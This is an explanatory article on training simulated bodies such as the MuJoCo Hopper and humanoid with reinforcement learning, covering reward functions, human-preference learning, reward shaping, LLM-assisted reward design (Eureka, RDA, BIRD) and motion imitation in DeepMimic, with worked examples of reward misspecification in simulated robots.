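# Training simulated bodies to perform complex movements from rewards and human judgement

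## What is being trained, and what tells it the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes to earn higher scores. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used it to get jointed figures in physics simulators to run, hop, flip and get up off the ground. The figures are crude, some little more than a few rods and hinges. Nobody scripts their movements. Instead, a neural network sets the force at every joint many times a second, and the aim of training is to find a network whose forces produce the movement the designer wants. Much of the difficulty is in conveying to the program what that movement is.

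### The body and its simulator

A simulated body is a tree of rigid parts. In MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that much of this research uses, a part with no joint is welded to its parent, and each joint adds some freedom of movement. A hinge, for example, lets a shin rotate about one axis at the knee. Each part has a mass, and the designer attaches simple shapes to it, such as capsules or boxes, so that the engine can detect when it touches something. Actuators act as motors or muscles, and each one turns a single number, the control signal, into a force. The designer chooses whether that number is the force itself or a target angle towards which the actuator pushes the joint.

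The engine advances time in small steps. At each step it works out where all the parts are, which shapes are in contact and how hard they press on each other, and from this it gets the acceleration at every joint. Google DeepMind's *Computation*, a chapter of the MuJoCo manual, gives the equation of motion:

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $\dot{v}$ is the acceleration at the joints; $M$ is the body's inertia; $c$ combines gravity and the forces that arise from the body's own motion; $\tau$ is the applied force, including that of the actuators; and $f$, the hard part to compute, is the force from contacts and other constraints, which $J^{T}$ converts into forces at the joints.

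The figure learns to move in a simulation that only approximates real physics. Large time steps make the simulation fast, but if they are too large, its values grow towards infinity, according to Google DeepMind's *Overview* of the engine. Contacts are slightly soft, so a loaded foot slowly slides along the ground unless the user takes extra measures to prevent it. By default, the engine also ignores collisions between a body part and its direct parent, so a forearm can sink into an upper arm.

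Most experiments use a few standard bodies that come with Gymnasium, a software library that the Farama Foundation maintains as the successor to OpenAI's Gym. The simplest legged body is the Hopper. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* entry, it is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, lower leg and foot, joined by three driven hinges. The simulation advances in steps of 0.002 seconds and each action lasts four steps, so the Hopper receives three new torques every 0.008 seconds. The table compares it with four other bodies, using figures from the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* entries and the foundation's figures for Walker2d.

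| Body | Form | Driven joints | Numbers observed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, two-dimensional | 3 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, two-dimensional | 6 | 17 |
| Walker2d | two legs, two-dimensional | 6 | 17 |
| Ant | four legs, three-dimensional | 8 | 105 |
| Humanoid | arms and legs, three-dimensional | 17 | 348 |

These counts are for the current versions, and "the humanoid" in an older paper may be a different simulated body. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a humanoid with 21 controlled dimensions.

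### Policy, episode and return

At each time step, the agent receives an observation. For the Hopper, this consists of the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three hinges, and six velocities, but not the distance travelled along the track. The agent sends back an action, which for the Hopper is a set of three torques. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is what training changes. An episode is one run from a starting pose until a fixed number of steps has passed (1,000 by default, or eight seconds for the Hopper) or a rule stops it earlier.

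The reward function gives the agent a number $r_t$ at each time step $t$. The return is the sum of these numbers over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the last step. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set $\gamma$ to 0.995 for their simulated robots. At that value, a reward 138 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. On the current Hopper, 138 steps take about 1.1 seconds, so when the leg pushes off, the reward for a good landing one second later still counts for a little over half its full value.

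### How training changes the policy

Policy-gradient methods make the policy slightly random. Instead of one fixed torque per joint, the network gives the centre of a bell curve, and the program draws the actual torque from that curve. The body moves for a while under these draws. A second estimate, the value function, predicts how much return to expect from each situation, and the difference between what an action led to and what the value function predicted is that action's advantage. Training then adjusts the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. In symbols, the estimated direction of change is

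$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $A_t$ is the estimated advantage at step $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that a policy with network weights $\theta$ gives to action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. Then the whole cycle repeats with the new policy. Nothing in the procedure depends on what the reward was meant to encourage. It will push just as hard towards a bad goal as towards a good one.

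Three algorithms recur in work on simulated movement, and they differ mainly in how much they let the policy change in one update and how they use old experience. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) sets a hard limit on how much the policy's action probabilities can change in each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a simpler substitute that discourages large changes by clipping. PPO compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Once the probability has changed by more than about 20% in the direction that improves the training objective, changing it further brings no additional improvement.

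Limiting how much the policy changes matters a good deal. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at 20%, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty on large changes, it was −0.39, because training on HalfCheetah left the policy far worse than random. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes PPO as among the most popular algorithms of its kind.

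TRPO and PPO learn from movements the current policy has just produced, so they need new ones after each round of updates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and keeps learning from it, so it needs fewer simulated steps. It also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the agent keeps trying different things. The choice between the two approaches is less obvious when the reward function changes during training, for example as people give new judgements, because the rewards stored with past experience go out of date. Christiano and colleagues faced this problem and chose TRPO for their robots, reasoning that policy-gradient methods had coped with changing rewards before.

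### Why complex movements are hard to learn

A humanoid policy has to produce 17 torques at every step, or 17,000 in a full episode, and most of them are useless on their own. A hard push from the hip helps a jump only if the knee and ankle also extend at the right moment. Random variation seldom produces such a combination, and when it does, the algorithm has no direct way to determine which torques helped, so it has to average over many trials.

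Contact makes this worse. The ground exerts no force on a foot in the air, but a moment later that foot may carry the whole body. A small change in timing can therefore determine whether the foot pushes off at all, so two nearly identical sequences of torques may end very differently.

An untrained Hopper falls almost at once, and under the default rules the episode ends when its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Early training data therefore consists mostly of the first moments of a fall. Ending episodes early is a sensible way to save computing time if the goal is to hop forwards, but the agent gets no practice at what comes later, which is the part that matters for some movements. If the only reward is for standing upright after a complete somersault, and no early trial gets that far, every trial earns the same reward and the algorithm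 has no basis for favouring one attempt over another.

The usual remedy is to train for a very large number of steps. Haarnoja and colleagues note that even relatively simple tasks can take millions. Schulman and colleagues used a million on each of their seven tasks, which at the Hopper's present step length would be a little over two hours of simulated time. Such numbers are practical because simulators can run many copies of a body side by side, and MuJoCo now has versions for graphics processors. With enough steps, the methods can produce movements that look difficult. In 2017, a simulated humanoid trained with PPO ran towards a moving target and got back on its feet while being pelted with cubes.

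### The backflip, and three ways to ask for it

Christiano and colleagues wanted the Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Anyone who watches a two-second video can tell whether it has done so. Writing the goal as a formula is harder, because the formula can only use quantities that the simulator supplies, such as the torso's height, angle and speed of rotation. A Hopper might earn a reward for backward rotation alone by toppling over and thrashing about on the ground, and it would earn a reward for height alone by jumping straight up. A reward for the finished flip would be close to the intention, but no early trial would earn it, which is the problem just described.

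The standard Hopper task is no help either. Its reward is 1 point per step for staying up, plus the forward speed, minus a small charge for large torques. Its limit on tilt would end the episode when the torso had turned through about 3% of a full circle. (Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their robotics tasks, because the point at which an episode stops already gives the agent information about the goal.)

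A designer can still write the reward for the backflip by hand, and people have done so. The designer has to know in advance which measurable quantities make up a good flip, choose weights for them, and foresee which other movements might also score well. But the reward then takes almost no computation, even when training runs for many millions of steps.

Another option is to supply a reference motion, a recorded or hand-made movement that the agent is rewarded for resembling. The designer no longer has to analyse the movement but needs an example of it that fits the body. A human performer can provide one for a humanoid, but not for the Hopper, which has one leg in the middle and no arms. Christiano and colleagues gave such differences from the human body as a reason to look beyond demonstrations. An animator could still draw the flip frame by frame, but the Hopper's joints might not be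 strong enough to perform it.

The remaining option is to have people judge the attempts. This suits the backflip well because they only need to recognise a better attempt when they see one. Judging takes time, and a person cannot grade every step of training that runs to hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Designers therefore usually collect judgements on a small sample of short clips and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. In the 2017 experiment, 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, were enough for the backflip. The designer gives up some control with this method, because the goal is stored in the reward model's weights and nobody can read it as they could a formula.

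### Intention, training reward and benchmark score

Three things are easy to confuse in any of these methods: the designer's intention, the training reward and the benchmark score. The intention is the movement the designer wants. The training reward is the number the algorithm maximises. The benchmark score is the measure used to grade the finished policy in a test environment. In the simplest experiments the training reward and the benchmark score are the same formula, which may be why people often speak as if there were only one "reward".

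The standard reward for the Gymnasium humanoid doesn't closely match its stated goal, which is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The Farama Foundation lists a default reward of 5 points per step for keeping the torso at a normal height and 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, less some small penalties. A humanoid that stood still for a whole episode would collect nearly 5,000 points, and it would have to run at 4 metres per second to double that. A policy with a respectable score may therefore mostly stand still. Researchers call a mismatch between a reward function and its designer's wishes reward misspecification. They call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward by exploiting that mismatch without doing what the designer intended.

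When people supply the judgements, the training reward is separate from the benchmark score. On the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained the agent on the reward model and used the environment's own reward only to grade the result. They first removed that reward's penalty for large torques, because a person watching a video cannot see them.

Benchmark formulas also change when errors are corrected. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* release notes record that, before the current version, a robot received its bonus for staying up even on a step where it had already fallen. In the previous version of the humanoid, a bug kept the penalty for hard contacts at zero. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview warns that training performance differs between the two versions, so a higher score in a newer paper does not necessarily mean that the robot runs better.

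The backflip has no benchmark score. Gymnasium's Hopper score rewards hopping forwards, so a perfect flip would score badly. Christiano and colleagues could only look at the result and publish the video.

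## Writing and revising a reward function

### The three terms of a locomotion reward

The standard Hopper reward (forward speed plus a bonus for staying up, minus a cost for large torques) is typical of running and hopping bodies. With the default weights that the Farama Foundation lists, the reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2$$

where $x_t$ is the torso's position along the track in metres, 0.008 seconds is the length of a step, and $a_t$ is the set of three torques. The Hopper gets the 1 only while it is still up.

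Only the speed term rewards movement. Backward movement counts as negative, so over an episode the term adds up to 125 points per metre of net forward distance. A Hopper that rocks back and forth on the spot gains nothing from it.

The bonus rewards the Hopper for staying on its foot. Toppling forwards also moves the torso forwards, and an untrained policy discovers toppling long before hopping. But a fall ends the episode, so a Hopper that topples at step 100 loses 900 points of bonus and any further distance it might have covered. The bonus also keeps the reward positive on most steps. If the penalties outweighed everything else, the best policy would be to fall immediately, because ending the episode would stop the losses.

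The control cost is tiny by comparison. Each control signal lies between −1 and 1, so driving all three joints as hard as possible subtracts 0.003 points per step. At that weight, the term does little except favour the gentler of two gaits that otherwise score equally. A designer who wants gentler movement can raise the weight, but if it is too high, the Hopper does best by standing still and collecting the bonus. The library lists a reward threshold of 3,800 points for the task, which a Hopper can reach by staying up for all 1,000 steps and averaging about 2.8 metres per second.

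### Termination rules, terrain and curricula

The rule that ends an episode is effectively part of the reward, because the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. On the Hopper, a fall loses the agent far more reward through the height and tilt limits than through any penalty written into the reward function. A designer can switch both limits off or change them separately, which matters for the backflip.

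Training on varied terrain can also produce more complex movement without changing the reward. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained several simulated bodies on varied terrain with obstacles, using a simple reward based on forward progress. The bodies learned to run, jump, crouch and turn, although the reward had no terms for jumping or crouching. Varied terrain has since become standard in training legged robots, usually as part of a curriculum, which starts with easy versions of a task and moves to harder ones once some measure of performance crosses a threshold.

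Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with one curriculum for terrain and another for speed. The program stored the current difficulty levels with the simulator, not with the trained network. When Bora loaded the network to begin the next stage of training, the terrain level dropped from 5.6 to 3.5, and the speed curriculum fell from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and did not rise again for 2,000 iterations. Training at these easier levels did nothing to maintain the skills that only the harder levels required. Saving the difficulty levels with the network's weights prevents this problem.

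### Giving hints without changing the goal

If the only reward comes at the end of a long movement, a designer will want to add smaller rewards for progress. Researchers call this reward shaping, and it can easily change which policy is best.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a bicycle that should reach a goal. Every move loses 1 point and arriving gains 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forwards now gains 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forwards and back again gains 1 point overall. Without discounting, a bicycle that repeats this forever scores higher than one that reaches the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that this happened in practice. Their simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for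 driving away, went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, which is higher for more promising states. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

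where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the bicycle example, the potential could rise by 3 with each move towards the goal. Moving forwards would still earn an extra 3 points, but moving back would now lose 3, so a round trip would cost 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

Every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. For each action available in state $s$, shaping changes the best return the agent can get after taking it by exactly $-\Phi(s)$, because the potentials gained and lost along the way cancel. This change is the same for every action, so their ranking stays the same. (If there is no discounting, the potential of the final state must be zero.) The returns of suboptimal policies change by the same amount, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original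 one. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other form of extra reward depending on states and actions carries this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task.

An upright Hopper is in the same pose before and after a complete backflip, so a potential that depends only on the pose has the same value at both moments. Without discounting, the shaping rewards for the whole flip therefore sum to zero. They can guide the Hopper through the flip, but some other term must reward the flip itself.

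The theorem also does not establish whether shaping speeds up learning. The ideal potential would be the best return achievable from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. In those cases a potential amounts to an initial guess, and a bad guess slows learning. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) warn that a potential must be designed carefully for the particular task to avoid hindering training.

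Most terms in practical rewards for legged robots don't have this form, so they lack the guarantee. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues note that well-designed shaping rewards can make learning much faster, while naive ones can conflict with the wanted behaviour and cause erratic performance without proper tuning.

### A backflip reward written by hand

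Alongside the Hopper that learned from human judgements, OpenAI's researchers wrote their own reward for the backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives it in full:

$$r = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The code computes these quantities from the observation `ob` and the action `a`. The table compares each one with the Farama Foundation's current list of Hopper observations.

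| Quantity | Code | What the Hopper documentation lists there |
|---|---|---|
| backroll | `-ob[7]` | angular velocity of the torso, with the sign reversed |
| height | `ob[0]` | height of the torso |
| vel_act | `a[0]*ob[8] + a[1]*ob[9] + a[2]*ob[10]` | the torque at thigh, leg and foot, each times the angular velocity of the same hinge |
| backslide | `-ob[5]` | horizontal velocity of the torso, with the sign reversed |

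All the indices match, so the formula still means what it meant in 2017. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation, backroll, by a factor that combines the other terms. A Hopper that jumps straight up without turning therefore gets nothing, and one that turns forwards usually gets a negative reward. The term vel_act is large when the joints push hard in the direction they are already moving, as they do in a powerful take-off. Travelling backwards raises the multiplier slightly. The simulator clips the observed velocities at 10, so spinning faster than 10 radians per second (about 1.6 turns per second) brings no further gain from backroll.

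To compare the terms using invented numbers, suppose the Hopper is turning backwards at 5 radians per second with its torso at a height of 1.2, a vel_act of 2 and a backslide of 1. The reward for that step is 5 × (1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 8.05. If it spins just as fast with its torso close to the ground, at a height of 0.4, and with vel_act and backslide both zero, the reward is 5 × 1.12 = 5.6. That is about 70% as much, even though the low spin looks nothing like a backflip.

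Nothing in the formula rewards landing upright. The code never uses the torso's angle, which is in the observation as `ob[1]`, and it doesn't check whether the foot is on the ground or whether a turn was completed. If the trained Hopper lands on its foot, that is probably because it needs the foot to push off for the next turn. If it found another way to keep rotating, the formula would give it no incentive to land at all.

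The termination rule can close part of this gap. The default height limit rules out the low spin, but the default tilt limit rules out any flip. A designer could remove the tilt limit and keep the height limit if the torso stays high enough during a proper flip.

Writing this reward took two hours, compared with less than an hour of judging clips for the other version. OpenAI considered the hand-written reward a success but found the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from human feedback. It based this judgement on two animations shown side by side, without ratings from anyone outside the project. Still, there is some reason to believe it, because the formula leaves out the parts of the movement that would make the flip elegant.

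### Two faults in ordinary reward terms

The backflip reward is unusual, but even routine terms can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Bora's humanoid provides two measured examples. It is 1.91 metres tall, and the policy controls 11 joints, ten in the legs and one at the waist.

The first fault made the trained policy creep forwards whenever it was commanded to stand still. Locomotion rewards often compare the body's velocity $v$ with a commanded velocity $c$ through a bell-shaped term, $\exp(-(c-v)^2/\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Bora set the width $\sigma$ to 0.5, so a humanoid commanded to stand still collected 0.85 of the full reward while drifting at 0.2 metres per second.

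The cause is the flat top of the bell, where the loss from drifting at a small speed $v$ is only about $v^2/\sigma^2$. Drifting may also have a small advantage, for example if stepping slightly forwards is easier than balancing in place. If that advantage grows in proportion to $v$, it exceeds the loss at low enough speeds, so the best speed can't be exactly zero, however small the advantage.

Bora fixes this by subtracting a penalty proportional to speed, $\lambda|v|$, whenever the command is zero. Standing still is then at least a local optimum, as long as $\lambda$ exceeds the reward gained per unit of drift speed. With a weight of 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

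The second fault came from leaving a joint out of the reward. Bora had copied a penalty on waist rotation from the configuration of another robot, which turns using its hips, and removed it for training on rough terrain. The waist then turned to its limit of 45 degrees and stayed there for every step. If no term covers a joint directly, its angle depends on its slight effect on the other terms. If turning further in one direction always increases the total reward, even slightly, the joint turns until it reaches its stop.

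This problem was not visible in the training logs. The policy with the twisted waist had a higher reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). A mild penalty on the squared distance from a neutral angle would have moved the optimum away from the limit, if it was strong enough to outweigh the slight push. Bora instead made the waist angle a command. During training, the policy receives a target angle, which is zero half the time and otherwise up to 0.7 radians to either side, and is rewarded for matching it.

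Both proofs are simple calculus and apply to any reward of this form. The work is a single-author preprint, and its measurements come from one simulated robot, trained in one continuous lineage from one random seed. They show that the faults can occur, but not how often.

### From trial and error to automatic revision

A designer who finds such a fault changes the reward and trains again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes this as a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy on it, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward.

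Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warned of two risks in revising a reward by trial and error. Designers can overfit the reward to their current training set-up, so that it works less well elsewhere, and they can end up with a reward that misstates the task. They base each revision on the last policy they watched, and the next policy may fail in a way they have not yet seen.

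Singh and colleagues separated the training reward from the measure of success in 2009, and later work writes the designer's problem as

$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces under reward $R$, and $F$ scores that policy by what the designer cares about. The best reward for training doesn't have to equal $F$. For instance, a designer teaching a robot hand to pick up an object might reward it for approaching and touching the object, while $F$ counts only successful lifts. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively through candidate rewards, which is feasible only for small problems.

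Language models that write code made a wider search for reward functions practical, because they can propose sensible rewards from a description of the task. In 2023, Language to Rewards had a language model set the weights of ready-made reward terms while a person typed corrections. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced the same year, had a language model write the entire reward function.

### How Eureka works

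Eureka gives a language model a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without the environment's own reward. The code shows which quantities are available. The model then writes a batch of reward functions, 16 in the published version, usually as weighted sums of several components. Eureka trains a separate policy on each reward function, grades every policy with a task score that a person has supplied, and keeps only the reward whose policy scored best.

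In a step Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, Eureka then sends the best-performing reward back to the language model with a summary of how each component's value changed during training. A component that stayed near zero may be too hard to earn, and one that is much larger than the others may need a smaller weight. The model uses this feedback to write the next batch of rewards, and the published version repeats the cycle five times.

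*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run of a robot arm learning to press a button. The model wrote eight rewards, and one policy trained on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model the training histories of its reaching, pressing and centring components so that the model could revise it. All eight rewards had passed the initial checks, so the only way to find out which ones worked was to train on them.

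*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards from Eureka and its early successors matched or surpassed those written by experts on standard locomotion and manipulation tasks. That made Eureka the usual starting point for later systems, most of which try to fix the same weakness, that Eureka needs a task score and gets only numerical feedback on the behaviour. For the backflip, somebody would have to write that score, and it could easily have the same gaps as the hand-written reward.

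### Replacing the score with a judge

One solution is to let people choose. REvolve (2025) was designed for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. People compare videos of the trained policies, and the system turns their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and adds their written criticisms to the language model's prompt. REvolve also keeps a population of rewards, which it changes and recombines, because a reward that loses one round may still contain a useful component. In-context preference learning similarly feeds people's rankings of videos back to the language model to help it write better rewards in the next round.

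The 2017 backflip experiment used human judgements to train a reward model. Here people only choose which piece of code to keep, so the final reward is still a formula that a designer can inspect and edit. The drawback is that people have to wait for complete training runs before they can compare results.

Other systems instead give the videos to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. In *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos*, Mahesheka, Xie and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a YouTube clip of a person or animal and a video of the simulated body. Gemini described how the body's movement should change, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the description into new reward code. In five rounds, this method taught an Ant to walk and jump like a spider and a humanoid to run and to land in a split. The rewards worked better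 than Eureka's and about as well as those from a version in which a person gave the feedback. The researchers measured this mainly with a scoring function that an expert had tuned by hand, but ten people also rated how closely the movements matched the videos.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) gives the vision-language model a larger role. RDA starts from a plain-language instruction, such as to go up to a package, get behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each with one component per subtask. RDA trains a policy on each reward and records videos. The model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score in a sentence or two. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

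In the package task, one early policy pushed the box to the goal by leaning its torso against it, which counted as a success by the benchmark's measure. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and described the hand contact as weak. It then rewrote the reward so that moving the box forwards earned points only while both hands were touching it. Over successive rounds, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68, while Eureka reached 0.28.

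The full comparison covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm (ManiSkill) and four whole-body tasks for a humanoid (HumanoidBench). In the table, "alignment" measures how well the behaviour matched the instruction, and "success" measures whether the policy reached the goal, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
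|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the short tabletop tasks, watching the videos made little difference. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka reached the goal about as often as RDA but more often did it in the wrong way, for example by throwing the package. When Lee and colleagues added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, the visual analysis accounted for most of the gain, raising alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

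The alignment figures need some caution because they come from GPT-4.1, another vision-language model, rather than from people. RDA selects rewards based on whether the result looks right to one such model, and a similar model then grades it, so a mistake that both make would not show up. RDA also had trouble when one subtask interfered with the next. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it.

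### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of these systems came with its own tasks, language model and training procedure, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduced the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD) to deal with this. BIRD implements 14 published methods as settings of a single program, so methods that select rewards in the same way run the same selection code.

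The main experiment compared six methods on 21 tasks, including the Gymnasium Hopper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six. Five of the methods, including Eureka, REvolve and RDA, generated eight rewards in each of five rounds and trained 40 policies per search. The sixth, CARD, tested one reward at a time and used about a tenth as much training.

REvolve did best on every group of tasks except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. No other method consistently beat the rest. But in these runs REvolve ranked its rewards by benchmark results rather than human preferences, so its lead is evidence for keeping a population of rewards, but not evidence for or against using human judges. CARD did worse than the others, though by less than one would expect given its small budget.

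Later rounds brought less and less improvement. One likely reason is that the language model mostly adjusted the weights of existing components and seldom changed the structure of the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also measured how far each reward was from the environment's official reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. This distance should have shrunk if the search were gradually rediscovering the official reward. On the robot-arm tasks, it shrank significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and grew in 10. Being closer to the official reward did not predict a better score either, so quite different formulas can evidently train a policy for the same task.

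A second experiment examined the design choices inside these methods. BIRD's developers switched on 30 of them, one choice or linked group at a time, in Eureka, RDA and CARD, and measured the effect on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- grading each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
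- using task success as the score for choosing between rewards
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They included giving the language model the environment's source code and reporting each reward component separately, both of which are central to Eureka as published. Adding tips on reward design to the prompt didn't clearly help either. These choices could still help on some tasks, since an average over nine tasks can hide an effect that is real on only a few. But the results suggest that designers' intuitions about how to revise a reward are a poor guide to what will work on a new task.

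BIRD's developers then built their own method from simple parts, starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The last one, ERA-U, beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. ERA-U adds five things to RDA. The language model writes down the idea behind a reward before writing the code, and the policy is kept from the point in training where its reward was highest. The judge gives a continuous score and receives numerical data from the simulator as well as images. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it chooses between rewards using the environment's official reward instead of the judge's rating.

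ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and the order held when the developers left out the tasks they had used during development. Older methods still had the highest average on 7 of 20 tasks, excluding one on which every method got full marks.

The developers did not test how much the results depend on the choice of language model, and the model's training data may have included these public benchmarks. A larger limitation is that the rankings are based on benchmark scores. Two of the developers watched the trained policies and found that those with high scores did not reliably perform the intended movement.

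## Rewarding likeness to a recorded movement

A reward for completing a task usually doesn't specify how the body should complete it. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, trained a simulated humanoid to throw a ball at a target and rewarded it only for how close the ball came. It hit the target in 93% of trials, but it ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it.

A designer could add a penalty for running, then another for each unwanted behavior the humanoid tried next. A reference motion makes most of these penalties unnecessary, because it shows what every joint should be doing at every moment. When Peng and colleagues rewarded the humanoid both for hitting the target and for resembling a recorded baseball pitch, it threw the ball and hit the target in 75% of trials. When they rewarded only resemblance to the pitch, it hit the target in 5% of trials, because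 the recorded pitch is the same wherever the target is.

Imitating the recording reduced accuracy somewhat in this test, but it can also help with the task. In a second test, the humanoid had to hit a target with its foot. It succeeded in 55% of trials when trained on the task alone and in 99% when also trained to imitate a recorded spinning kick. The recording probably helped by leading it to a kind of kick it would seldom have found by chance.

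### The tracking reward in DeepMimic

A recording contains poses but no forces, so the policy still has to work out how to produce the movement. In DeepMimic it sets target angles for the joints 30 times a second. Besides the state of the body, it observes a phase, a number that rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end. At each step, the reward compares the body with the recorded pose for that phase:

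$$r^{I} = 0.65\,r^{p} + 0.1\,r^{v} + 0.15\,r^{e} + 0.1\,r^{c}$$

Each of the four terms is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. In the table, $e$ is the error in the quantity that the term compares.

| Term | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, $r^p$ | orientation of each joint, in radians | $\exp(-2\sum e^2)$ |
| Velocity, $r^v$ | angular velocity of each joint | $\exp(-0.1\sum e^2)$ |
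| End-effector, $r^e$ | positions of the hands and feet, in metres | $\exp(-40\sum e^2)$ |
| Centre of mass, $r^c$ | position of the body's centre of mass, in metres | $\exp(-10\,e^2)$ |

If there is also a task, the total reward is 0.7 times this imitation reward plus 0.3 times the task reward.

Suppose one knee is bent 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) too far, which puts the foot 8 centimetres out of place, and everything else matches. The pose term is then exp(−0.08) = 0.923 and the end-effector term is exp(−0.256) = 0.774. The reward for that step is 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.774 + 0.1 = 0.916, about 8% below the maximum. If both errors double, the reward drops to 0.726. The pose term adds up the squared errors of all the joints before taking the exponential, so ten joints that are each 0.2 radians out would reduce the pose term to 0.45.

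The same formulas give very little guidance when the body is far from the reference. With one hand half a metre out of place, the end-effector term is already below 0.0001, and moving the hand a few centimetres closer barely changes it. The same is true of most of the body when an untrained humanoid is lying on the floor while the recorded performer is upside down in the air.

### Starting in mid-air and stopping early

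DeepMimic deals with this partly by starting episodes at random moments in the recording, with the body in the recorded pose and moving at the recorded speed. Peng and colleagues call this reference state initialization. Some backflip episodes therefore start in mid-air with the turn half done, so the policy can learn to land before it can take off, and it receives the high reward for rotating in the air early in training. The method requires a simulator that can put the body into any state, which is difficult to do with a physical robot.

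They also end an episode when the head, torso or certain other parts touch the ground, so that the training data do not fill up with failed attempts to get off the floor.

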